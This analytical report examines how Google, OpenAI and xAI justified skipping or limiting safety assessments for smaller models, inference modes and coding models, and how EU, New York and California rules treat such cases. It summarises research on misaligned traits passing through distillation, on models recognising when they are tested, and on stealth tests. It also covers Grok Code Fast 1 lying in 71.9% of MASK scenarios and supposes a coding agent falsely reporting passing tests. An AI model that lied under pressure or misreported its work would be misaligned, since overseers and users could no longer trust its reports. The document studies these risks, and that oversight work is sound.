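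Google advertised in its launch post, *Gemini 3 Flash*, that the smaller model beat Gemini 3 Pro at coding. The table compares the two using scores collected in LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* and measurements from *Gemini 3 Flash* by Epoch AI, an independent research group.

| Benchmark | Flash (%) | Pro (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 76.2 | LLM Stats |
| SWE-bench Verified, independent run | 75 | 73 | Epoch AI |
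| τ²-bench (customer service tasks with tools) | 90.2 | 85.4 | LLM Stats |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 33.6 | 31.1 | LLM Stats |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.2 | 81.0 | LLM Stats |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 96 | 91 | Epoch AI |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 47.6 | 54.2 | LLM Stats |
| GPQA Diamond | 89 | 93 | Epoch AI |

Flash also beat Pro on Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which test long tasks that require software tools, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash with Pro-level performance, rolling out now* (2025). Pro still led on most of the benchmarks that LLM Stats tracks, and Epoch AI's combined index puts the models one point apart, at 152 and 153. So Google was right that Flash was less capable on average, but the difference was small.

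According to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Google's Logan Kilpatrick on Gemini 3 Flash* (2025), Kilpatrick, who leads developer relations for Google's AI products, attributed the reversals to about a month's worth of post-training improvements in Flash that were not ready when Pro shipped. If so, testing Pro in November could not have shown the effects of those improvements.

None of this suggests that Flash was dangerous. Most of its leads were small, and it trailed on Terminal-Bench, which is probably closer to hacking than SWE-bench is. But the safety margin in cybersecurity was already thin, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed one of Google's alert thresholds, and Google said Flash significantly outperformed that model on a range of benchmarks. A few automated hacking exercises would have been better evidence of Flash's hacking ability than a general statement about capability.

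### How Google's reasoning changed in 2026

Google published six more model cards for Flash and Flash-Lite models between March and September 2026. In five of them, it relied on another model's assessment.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Assessment relied on | What Google reported about the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A comparison, without results |
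| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A comparison, and extra cybersecurity testing |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A comparison, and extra cybersecurity testing |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A comparison, without results |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | None | Findings in every risk area |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | A comparison, without results |

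By May, Google could no longer easily call its newest Flash model less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the benchmark table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 measures with scores for both. The results were closer in an independent comparison on Princeton HAL's *Provider* page, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 76.2% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but 80.8% to 82.1% on the customer service test τ-bench.

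Google therefore changed its argument for 3.5 Flash. It conceded that the model "excels at agents and coding" but said it had no "material increases in performance" relevant to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, Google also ran extra tests in that area and found that 3.5 Flash was below the capability threshold, though it did not publish the scores. This argument is better than the one for Gemini 3 Flash because it concerns dangerous abilities rather than general ones and includes new tests in cybersecurity, where the margin was smallest.

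The same argument is harder to accept for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every benchmark listed. It scored 49% to Pro's 12% on DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, and 63.9% to Pro's 42.6% on MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Machine-learning research is one of the risk areas in Google's framework, so it is odd to report no material increase there. Google could reply that its thresholds concern speeding up or automating AI research, and that a model can get much better at separate engineering problems while still being far from those thresholds. This may well be true, but the argument then depends on how far 3.6 Flash is from the thresholds, which Google would need to show.

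A month later, Google tested a Flash model across the whole framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no capability threshold but reached alert thresholds in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and actionable information about every stage of both scenarios they tried. Google still judged the model below the capability threshold because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to get certain details. The model also had better situational awareness than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could tell when it was in a test, but it could not get around the test's restrictions.

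The cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash mention an earlier alert only for cybersecurity. The weapons result for 3.7 Flash shows that a model sold as the fast, cheap option can trigger a warning in an area where Google had been relying on an older Pro model's results. It doesn't show that 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash would also have reached an alert threshold, since 3.7 Flash was a clear improvement on them.

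In September, Google used 3.7 Flash as the reference model for 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) again cites the lack of material increases in the relevant areas. The reference model was recent and fully tested, but it had reached alert thresholds in two areas. Unlike the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, the 3.8 Flash card mentions no extra testing in either area.

### Flash-Lite and o3-mini

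The inference is most convincing when the small model is much weaker. Google made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for simple, high-volume work such as translation. It scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose assessment Google relied on, scored 44.4%. With a gap that large, Google would probably have learned little from running a full set of expert tests on Flash-Lite.

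That gap had partly closed by July. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that the newer model scored 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the same score Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash-Lite also scored higher than Pro on a test of professional office work, 1140 to 965 on a chess-style rating scale. It remained far behind on command-line tasks, 54.0% to 73.8%, so relying on Pro was still fairly reasonable. But Google was using the same reference model for a much stronger Flash-Lite, and the card lists no extra cybersecurity tests.

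Price matters too, as it did with GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results would be a good upper limit on what Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could do in a single attempt, but not necessarily on what someone could do with a fixed budget, because Flash-Lite cost an eighth of what Google charged for Pro.

OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of January 2025, about eleven weeks before the full o3, so there was no published assessment of the larger model to rely on. OpenAI tested o3-mini and rated it "medium" for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as improving AI systems. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, including the larger o1. OpenAI's later benchmark figures are consistent with this result, since o3-mini beat o1 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI would have missed this increase in autonomy if it had assumed that a mini model must be less capable than its existing flagship.

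### What a student keeps from its teacher

Distillation can transfer much of a large model's reasoning ability to a smaller one. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond. R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% and 71.5%. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, and it scored only 47.0% and 55.0%.

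Small models seem to lose more factual knowledge than reasoning ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, only slightly below Gemini 3 Flash. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts, Google measured 43.3% for Flash-Lite and Epoch AI measured 67% for Gemini 3 Flash, though the comparison is rough because the testers differ. If the pattern holds for dangerous subjects, relying on the larger model's assessment is safer for weapons risks that depend on obscure knowledge than for hacking or AI research, where persistence and skill with tools matter more.

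A student may also fail to pick up abilities that its teacher has but never displays. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained models to suppress an ability, such as arithmetic or Korean, and then distilled them into new students trained from scratch. Fine-tuning usually restores the suppressed ability quickly in the original model, but the students relearned it much more slowly. This is reassuring about students trained from scratch on a teacher that refuses dangerous requests, but less so about a student that starts from an existing pretrained model, which may already have the dangerous knowledge.

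A distilled model can pick up unwanted traits from its teacher through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12%. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, its students gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Developers often distill within one model family, so checking the training text for harmful content may not be enough.

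### Safeguards need their own tests

A larger model's assessment can also cover how well its safeguards work, but those results carry over to a smaller model less well than capability results do. A distilled model learns refusals from the larger model only if the training data includes them. Distillation on mathematics and code may transfer the larger model's reasoning without its refusals, or weaken refusals that the smaller model already had.

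*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's distilled version of Meta's Llama with the Llama model DeepSeek had started from. The distilled version was better at reasoning but less safe.

Google tests some of the safeguards in its small models directly. It ran automated content safety tests and manual red-teaming on Gemini 3 Flash, which broke Google's text rules 3.1% less than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These tests sometimes find differences that wouldn't show up in a capability comparison. Google judged Gemini 3.8 Flash similar to 3.7 Flash in dangerous capabilities, but its automated measure of violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points higher for 3.8 Flash. Google says it reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the overwhelming majority were false positives or not egregious.

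Other safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, run outside the model. A developer can put the same classifier in front of a small model and a large one, but anyone who distills a model from its public outputs, or downloads an open-weight distilled model, gets whatever capability carried over, but not the classifier.

### The European Union's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed official version of the inference that a larger model's assessment can cover a smaller one (European Commission, 2025). It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. This is decided separately for each risk, so a small model could qualify for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

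A reference model must meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

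The new model must then pass a comparison:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

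The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories must still complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, but they don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gave the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The speaker said that if the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar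 safeguards, it has very little extra to do for them.

An earlier draft seems to have put more weight on whether the new model was derived from the reference model. METR's template to help companies comply with the third draft has a section on "Safely derived models", which the updated template from METR (2025) calls "Similarly safe or safer models". The final rule doesn't require the new model to be derived from the reference model. This is an improvement, because a shared origin is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, and the final rule requires the comparison even when the models share an origin.

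The rule still lets a model released before July 2025 serve as a reference even if nobody published an assessment of it, which could include GPT-4.1. This gap should matter less each year, because new models soon outscore old ones. The more lasting problem is that developers decide which benchmarks are "relevant" and which gains are "minor". Gemini 3 Flash's lead of about two points on SWE-bench might count as minor. A developer that counts machine-learning engineering as relevant to loss of control would find it much harder to call Gemini 3.6 Flash's 21-point lead on MLE-Bench minor. The Code defines loss of control to include models that autonomously improve AI systems.

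The Code seems to prevent long chains of inference. A model released after July 2025 can become a reference only by completing the full process itself, so a developer can't easily justify each small model by pointing to the last one it excused. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### Distillation in New York and California

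New York's legislature instead treated distillation as a reason to cover a model. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by "knowledge distillation" from one of these, if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The clause did not require the same company to have made both models, so it could reach a competitor that trained its own model on a frontier model's answers. The EU exemption would rarely help such a competitor, which wouldn't know enough about the frontier model to use it as a reference.

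New York has since amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law, so whether the Act covers a distilled model now depends on the amended definition rather than that clause. This matters because a student model can fall below California's compute threshold if its developer trains it from scratch and doesn't have to count the computation that went into its teacher.

### When a parent's assessment is enough

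The best evidence for relying on a parent model's assessment would be scores for both models on the same inexpensive tests in each risk area. The developer should test the final version of the small model, after all its post-training, and give it the same tools and at least as much inference compute as the parent. If the small model scores no higher on any test, and the parent was well below the capability threshold, there is little reason to repeat the expensive expert tests. For a quantized copy with no further training, a quick check would probably be enough. An open model needs a stricter comparison that includes fine-tuning, since attackers can fine-tune it too.

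If the parent model has reached an alert threshold, the developer should test the small model fully in that area, because even a modest gain could then matter. The developer should always test the small model's refusals and resistance to jailbreaks directly.

A small model's name, size, price or lower average score is not good evidence that a larger model's assessment covers it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for example, scored 54.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly above the 54.2% scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google was using as the upper limit for its own small models.

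## Gemini 3 Deep Think, treated as a mode of an already tested model

In February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode in which a Gemini model uses extra inference compute on a hard question before answering. Google published no safety report with the upgrade, and at first said that its existing tests of the underlying model covered the new version. Google could argue that there was no new model to test, whereas for the Flash models it had to argue that a separate, smaller model was no more dangerous than Gemini Pro.

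That argument works only if the underlying model is the same and the extra computation doesn't make it much more dangerous. Google's later statements strongly suggest that the model was different.

### The release and Google's explanations

Google announced the upgrade on February 12 in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The post calls Deep Think a "specialized reasoning mode" and doesn't mention safety tests. Google AI Ultra subscribers got access that day, and researchers, engineers and companies could apply to use it through the API. This was a much smaller audience than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in its first weeks, but anyone willing to pay could subscribe.

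The table compares the upgrade with Gemini 3 Pro, using figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. The scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which rates competitive programmers on a chess-style scale.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1 | 84.6 |
| International Math Olympiad 2025 | 14.3 | 81.5 |
| Codeforces | 2512 | 3455 |
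| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 37.5 | 48.4 |
| International Chemistry Olympiad 2025, theory | 69.6 | 82.8 |
| International Physics Olympiad 2025, theory | 76.3 | 87.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0 | 81.5 |

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the two are level on questions with images. But the gains in mathematics and abstract reasoning are very large for an update to an existing product. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that it "seems nuts" if Google hadn't produced a system card. Calvin also worried about incentives, because companies that disclose risks get criticized for them while companies that publish nothing "get a free pass".

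According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first responded to questions from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, by saying that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had also run "additional safety evaluations", and that these had confirmed the model was safe to release.

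According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, after Google corrected its first statement, its position was that it did not think the upgrade's greater capability triggered its Frontier Safety Framework, but it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz was glad about the tests but called the delay "unacceptable".

The second answer makes the first look weaker. If Google needed extra tests to confirm that Deep Think was safe, its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro was not enough. If it ran them only as a precaution, it could have said so at launch.

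### Which model Deep Think ran on

On February 19, a week after the Deep Think upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers to that upgrade and calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Willison concluded that Deep Think had been "our first exposure to the 3.1 family", and SiliconANGLE (2026) read the post the same way.

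Google has since made the connection more explicit. Its end-of-month summary, *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026), lists Deep Think as part of the Gemini 3.1 release. On the product page, Google DeepMind now attributes the February scores to "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think" and says the mode is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores for ARC-AGI-2, Codeforces and Humanity's Last Exam match those Google announced on February 12, so this is the same system under a new name.

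Deep Think therefore almost certainly ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, or on a version so similar that the difference hardly matters. The main evidence against this is the spokesperson's first statement. Gallagher is more cautious and writes only that people "appear to have had access to an unannounced frontier model" during the week before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out.

The scores also fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so 46 points of the improvement came from moving from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, and only 7.5 came from turning on Deep Think.

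Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the new model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro", and on a charitable reading of the first statement, the spokesperson may have had this in mind. The current version of Google's safety framework counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro might well meet that definition, although Google had not published it in February. But calling it the same model would not have settled whether it needed a new assessment, because the framework also has a rule for new versions of a model Google has already assessed.

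### Google's rule for later versions

Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, was in force when Google released the upgrade. In it, Google promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another for any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To check for these, Google runs general tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning, for instance after a training run.

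According to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full set of weapons tests on a similar, slightly earlier version of the model. Its general tests found no material change in the final version, so Google ran only limited extra tests on it. Repeating the full set would probably have taught Google little.

The rule is much harder to reconcile with what Google said about Deep Think. Google lists reasoning among the areas it uses to detect a material increase, and the score on a well-known reasoning benchmark had nearly tripled. If Deep Think ran on a new model, the framework required an assessment because this was its first deployment. If it ran on a new version of Gemini 3 Pro, the jump in performance should have been enough to require one.

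Google had two possible grounds for not doing a full new assessment. It could argue that a mode is neither a model nor a version, as its first statement roughly implied. It could also rely on a clause that lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", but it would have needed some evidence that the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro was still appropriate. The rule requires an assessment but doesn't set a date for publishing it, so Google could have complied on February 12 without publishing anything.

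On April 17, 2026, Google loosened this rule in version 3.1. Google now requires another full assessment of a later version only if both of these are true:

- The model has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
- Google believes the increase "could materially undermine" its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The second condition has a precedent in version 3.0, where Google gave the possibility of a weakened justification as the reason for reassessing a model after a material change. Version 3.1 requires a reassessment only if Google believes that this possibility is real. The ARC-AGI-2 score alone made a strong case for reassessing Deep Think under the old rule. Under the new one, Google could agree that Deep Think reasons far better than Gemini 3 Pro but decide that this doesn't threaten its conclusions on weapons or cyberattacks.

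The change is reasonable because a model can get much better at drawing animated graphics, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, without becoming any more useful to someone planning an attack. Repeating the full procedure for every improved model would waste a lot of scarce expert time.

The weakness is in how Google forms its belief. Google starts with what it calls a material capability change assessment, which compares the new version with the last one to go through the full procedure. It looks at the model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. Google "may" then run light versions of its dangerous capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the thresholds, but these tests are optional.

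Fixing the comparison to the last fully assessed version is an improvement, because Google can't release five small updates in a row and compare each one only with the update before it. But Google's glossary gives an odd example of an increase that could undermine the case for acceptable risk, in which the new version reaches a capability threshold that the last one did not. The purpose of the full assessment is to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so if Google used that example as its standard, it would have to know the result before deciding to run the tests. The word "could" in the rule leaves room for a more cautious reading, and the light tests would help.

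*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Frontier Risk review by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the new version an improvement overall. It says the clearer process makes it easier to see how Google meets its legal obligations when it updates a model. But it finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, and that the new governance section doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when staff disagree. Both gaps matter more now that the rule depends on what Google believes.

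California's SB 53, which requires reports on new and "substantially modified" frontier models, was already in force when Google upgraded Deep Think. Arguably, a report on Gemini 3.1 Pro was due on February 12. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google says it uses its two conditions to decide "whether a substantial modification has been made". That is very close to the law's wording, so Google may now be using the same test to decide when the law applies.

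### The safety buffer

Google can skip some assessments because it sets each alert threshold below the corresponding capability threshold, leaving a gap that Google DeepMind calls a "safety buffer". Google assumes, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, that no model will cross the whole gap before the next round of tests.

Suppose the alert threshold on some test is a score of A and the capability threshold is a higher score, C. If the latest model scored below A, a later one can reach C only by gaining more than C − A. The assumption is safe as long as no model gains that much between rounds. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card doesn't include the length of the interval or the scores that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is wide enough. Google says it may test more often or move an alert threshold if progress speeds up.

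In cybersecurity, the buffer could not justify releasing the new Deep Think without tests, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. That result showed only that Gemini 3 Pro itself was below the capability threshold. The buffer was a better argument in the other risk areas, where Gemini 3 Pro had stayed below the alert thresholds, but this argument assumes that the new model was an ordinary improvement.

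### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own assessment

Six months earlier, Google had treated Deep Think as a model, releasing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on August 1, 2025 with a separate model card. Google described it there as "an enhanced reasoning model" that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google had also trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques and given it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, so its gains did not come from inference compute alone.

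Google ran its full set of dangerous capability tests because of what it called "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new model scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% on the 2025 International Math Olympiad, compared with 31.6%. The February 2026 upgrade gained about 11 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 67 on the Olympiad. Google may have scored the models differently each time, but it is hard to see why the 2025 differences were exceptional if the 2026 ones were not.

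The 2025 tests were worth running. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved all 13 of the medium-difficulty exercises in breaking into a simulated server, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 10. On the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, it scored 0.96 on average, up from 0.73. Most importantly, it reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had not done. Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the capability threshold as well.

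As a precaution, Google added interventions to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, monitored how people used it, and restricted accounts that abused it. It had assessed the model without these safeguards, so the test results reflected the model's underlying ability. By November, Google had completed further analysis and concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

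Deep Think is the best evidence that a reasoning mode can use up the safety buffer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the alert threshold for weapons. If Google had relied on that result and released Deep Think as a setting without testing it, it would have missed a model that its own experts could not, for a time, place below the capability threshold. Google learned only by testing that the model was below that threshold and the buffer had held.

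With Gemini 3, Google stopped presenting Deep Think as a separate model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls it "an optional setting" that improves performance on complex problems "at time of inference". Google still gave it to safety testers before subscribers, according to its November 2025 announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

### The evaluation published with Gemini 3.1 Pro

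The model card of February 19 finally covered the upgraded mode. Google DeepMind reports "a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro (focusing on Deep Think mode)" and concludes that the model reached no capability threshold. The model reached only one alert threshold, in cybersecurity, which earlier models had also reached. The table compares the results with those for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Risk area | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
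|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and "occasionally actionable" information, without enough detail to help significantly | "Highly accurate and actionable" information, still incomplete at critical stages |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, 0 of 13 in a newer one | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro; no scores given |
| Harmful manipulation | No significant change from earlier models | Same maximum effect on people's beliefs as Gemini 3 Pro |
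| Machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests | Almost 100% success on three situational awareness tests that no other model had solved consistently; stealth about the same |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 1 on RE-Bench, which means it did better on average than the human reference solutions. On one problem, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's overall score as "substantially below" the alert threshold for AI research, but described Gemini 3.1 Pro's average only as below the threshold.

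These results are good evidence that releasing Deep Think on February 12 was not dangerous by Google's standards. They also show that the evaluation Google first cited was out of date. The new model was better at cyberattacks and machine-learning research, did better on some tests of situational awareness, and gave more usable answers about weapons. Google could not have learned any of this from the Gemini 3 Pro report.

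The card doesn't give the dates of Google's tests, so it doesn't establish whether they were complete when subscribers got access. A full evaluation across five risk areas, part of it on two configurations of the model, would be hard to start and finish in a week. Google had therefore probably done much of the work before February 12, and the "additional safety evaluations" its spokesperson mentioned may have been these. If so, Google had a better defense than its first statement. It could have said that it had tested the new model and would publish the results in a week, much as it had told reporters that the Gemini 2.5 Pro report was forthcoming.

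Google ran this evaluation "following FSF protocols", meaning the procedures of its Frontier Safety Framework. This is hard to reconcile with its position that the Deep Think upgrade did not trigger the framework. Google published a full evaluation of the same system once it had a new version number.

Mowshowitz thought the card was "way better than nothing" but unacceptable for a true frontier candidate, because Google gave only brief summaries. In cybersecurity, the one area where the model had passed an alert threshold, the summary contains no numbers.

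### Whether models should be tested at high inference compute

Before Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, many people believed Google's first explanation, that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computation and better scaffolding (software that calls a model repeatedly and combines the results). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Brown argues that a model no longer has one level of capability, because its performance depends on how much computation it can use while answering. On the hardest tests, the gap between a single model's low and high settings is massive. Developers wrote most of their safety frameworks around 2023, before this was true.

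Brown concluded that anyone willing to build a scaffold and spend enough could already get capabilities far beyond Deep Think's, whether or not Google released it. Brown therefore argued that developers should test a model at high spending when they first release it, for example by asking how it would do with $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. Brown thought that if Google had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety, apart from giving casual users a good scaffold.

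In a simple case, a model uses extra inference compute to attempt a task repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 2%, 35 attempts give about an even chance and 150 give 95%. But this helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can often find out by running the code, while a novice with 150 different laboratory protocols has no easy way to pick the right one. Extra inference compute may therefore raise some risks much more than others, so a developer can't assume that a result for one risk holds for the rest.

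Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but objected to treating the scaffold as a detail. He argued that if outsiders could build a scaffold as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one at launch, and other developers should do the same with their models. If they could not, Deep Think needed its own tests.

Mowshowitz also argued that packaging such ability in an easy-to-use product is a large part of what makes it dangerous. Much of the difficulty in using a lot of inference compute is working out how to use it well. A product that lets anyone spend $1,000 and get $1,000 worth of useful computation removes that difficulty, which makes malicious users substantially more capable in practice. Present safeguards work partly because attacks take effort and know-how, so a release that saves people the effort can raise the risk even if experts gain nothing from it.

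This reply seems right and is compatible with Brown's proposal. A developer that tests at high spending learns how capable a model could become with skilled users, but not how many people have the skill. That number changes when an app offers the ability through a button.

Under Brown's proposal, a hundred test questions at $1,000 each would cost $100,000, which Google can easily afford but many outside testers can't. The results would also go out of date as prices fall, because the same budget would buy more computation every year. One partial solution is to publish costs with scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation does for its puzzles. It reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.96 per task.

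Google tried something similar in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind found that, after accounting for inference costs, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it. Even at high levels of inference, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable. This supports Google's view that the mode added little danger, at least in hacking. It is weaker evidence about inference compute in general, because hacking takes many steps with feedback after each one, and an attacker might do better by paying for more steps or attempts than for longer thought about each answer. Google also didn't publish the inference budgets, so it is unclear how much inference the "high" levels involved.

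Version 3.1 of the framework partly meets Brown's proposal. In version 3.0, Google promised to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations". Version 3.1 adds inference compute to the list, though Google decides how much is appropriate. But Google checks for material capability change when a post-training run ends, and a developer can add a new mode or a better scaffold to an existing model without further training. Google could still choose to check such a release, but the rule would not trigger a check.

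## Grok Code Fast 1 and OpenAI's 2026 releases, where a written rule was said not to apply

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a reported lying rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

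xAI's rule specified a test, a numerical limit and a consequence, unlike Google's standard of a "material increase in performance". Grok Code Fast 1 scored almost 22 points over the limit, so xAI could only argue that the rule did not cover the model.

### What MASK measures

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released MASK in March 2025 to separate lying from being wrong. A model that repeats a false belief is mistaken, but it isn't lying. The benchmark therefore has to establish what the model believes before it can judge what the model says:

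1. Testers ask about a fact in neutral ways and check that the model gives a consistent answer.
2. They put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. For example, its instructions might make it a press officer for a company with a faulty product.
3. They compare the two answers. If the second contradicts the first, the model has lied. If the model dodges the question, it has neither lied nor been honest.

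The score of 71.9% therefore means that Grok Code Fast 1 usually said things it did not believe when the situation pushed it to. It does not measure how often the model lied to its ordinary users.

### Whether intended use is a good excuse

xAI's argument has something to it. Much of the pressure in MASK comes from instructions and assigned roles, and a coding model that follows instructions closely may go along with a role that requires lying. Programmers seldom ask a coding tool to write misleading press statements. A high score could partly reflect obedience, which is mostly what they want from such a tool.

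But xAI used MASK to measure loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Gallagher replies that this risk is arguably greater for a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and then reports what it did. If it falsely reports that the software passed its tests, the user may not find out for some time.

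MASK doesn't measure that kind of lie directly, so the score is weak evidence about how honestly the model reports on its work. Given its argument, xAI should have replaced MASK for coding models with a more relevant test, such as Anthropic's measure of how often Claude cheats on impossible coding tasks. The argument doesn't justify releasing a model that had failed the only honesty limit in the framework.

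The timing also counts against xAI. The framework was only a week old, and xAI must have known by then that it was about to release a coding model, so it could have written in an exception for such models. Without a written exception, "intended use" is a description the developer chooses, much as "experimental" was for Google. Customers can also use a model through an API for things the developer didn't intend.

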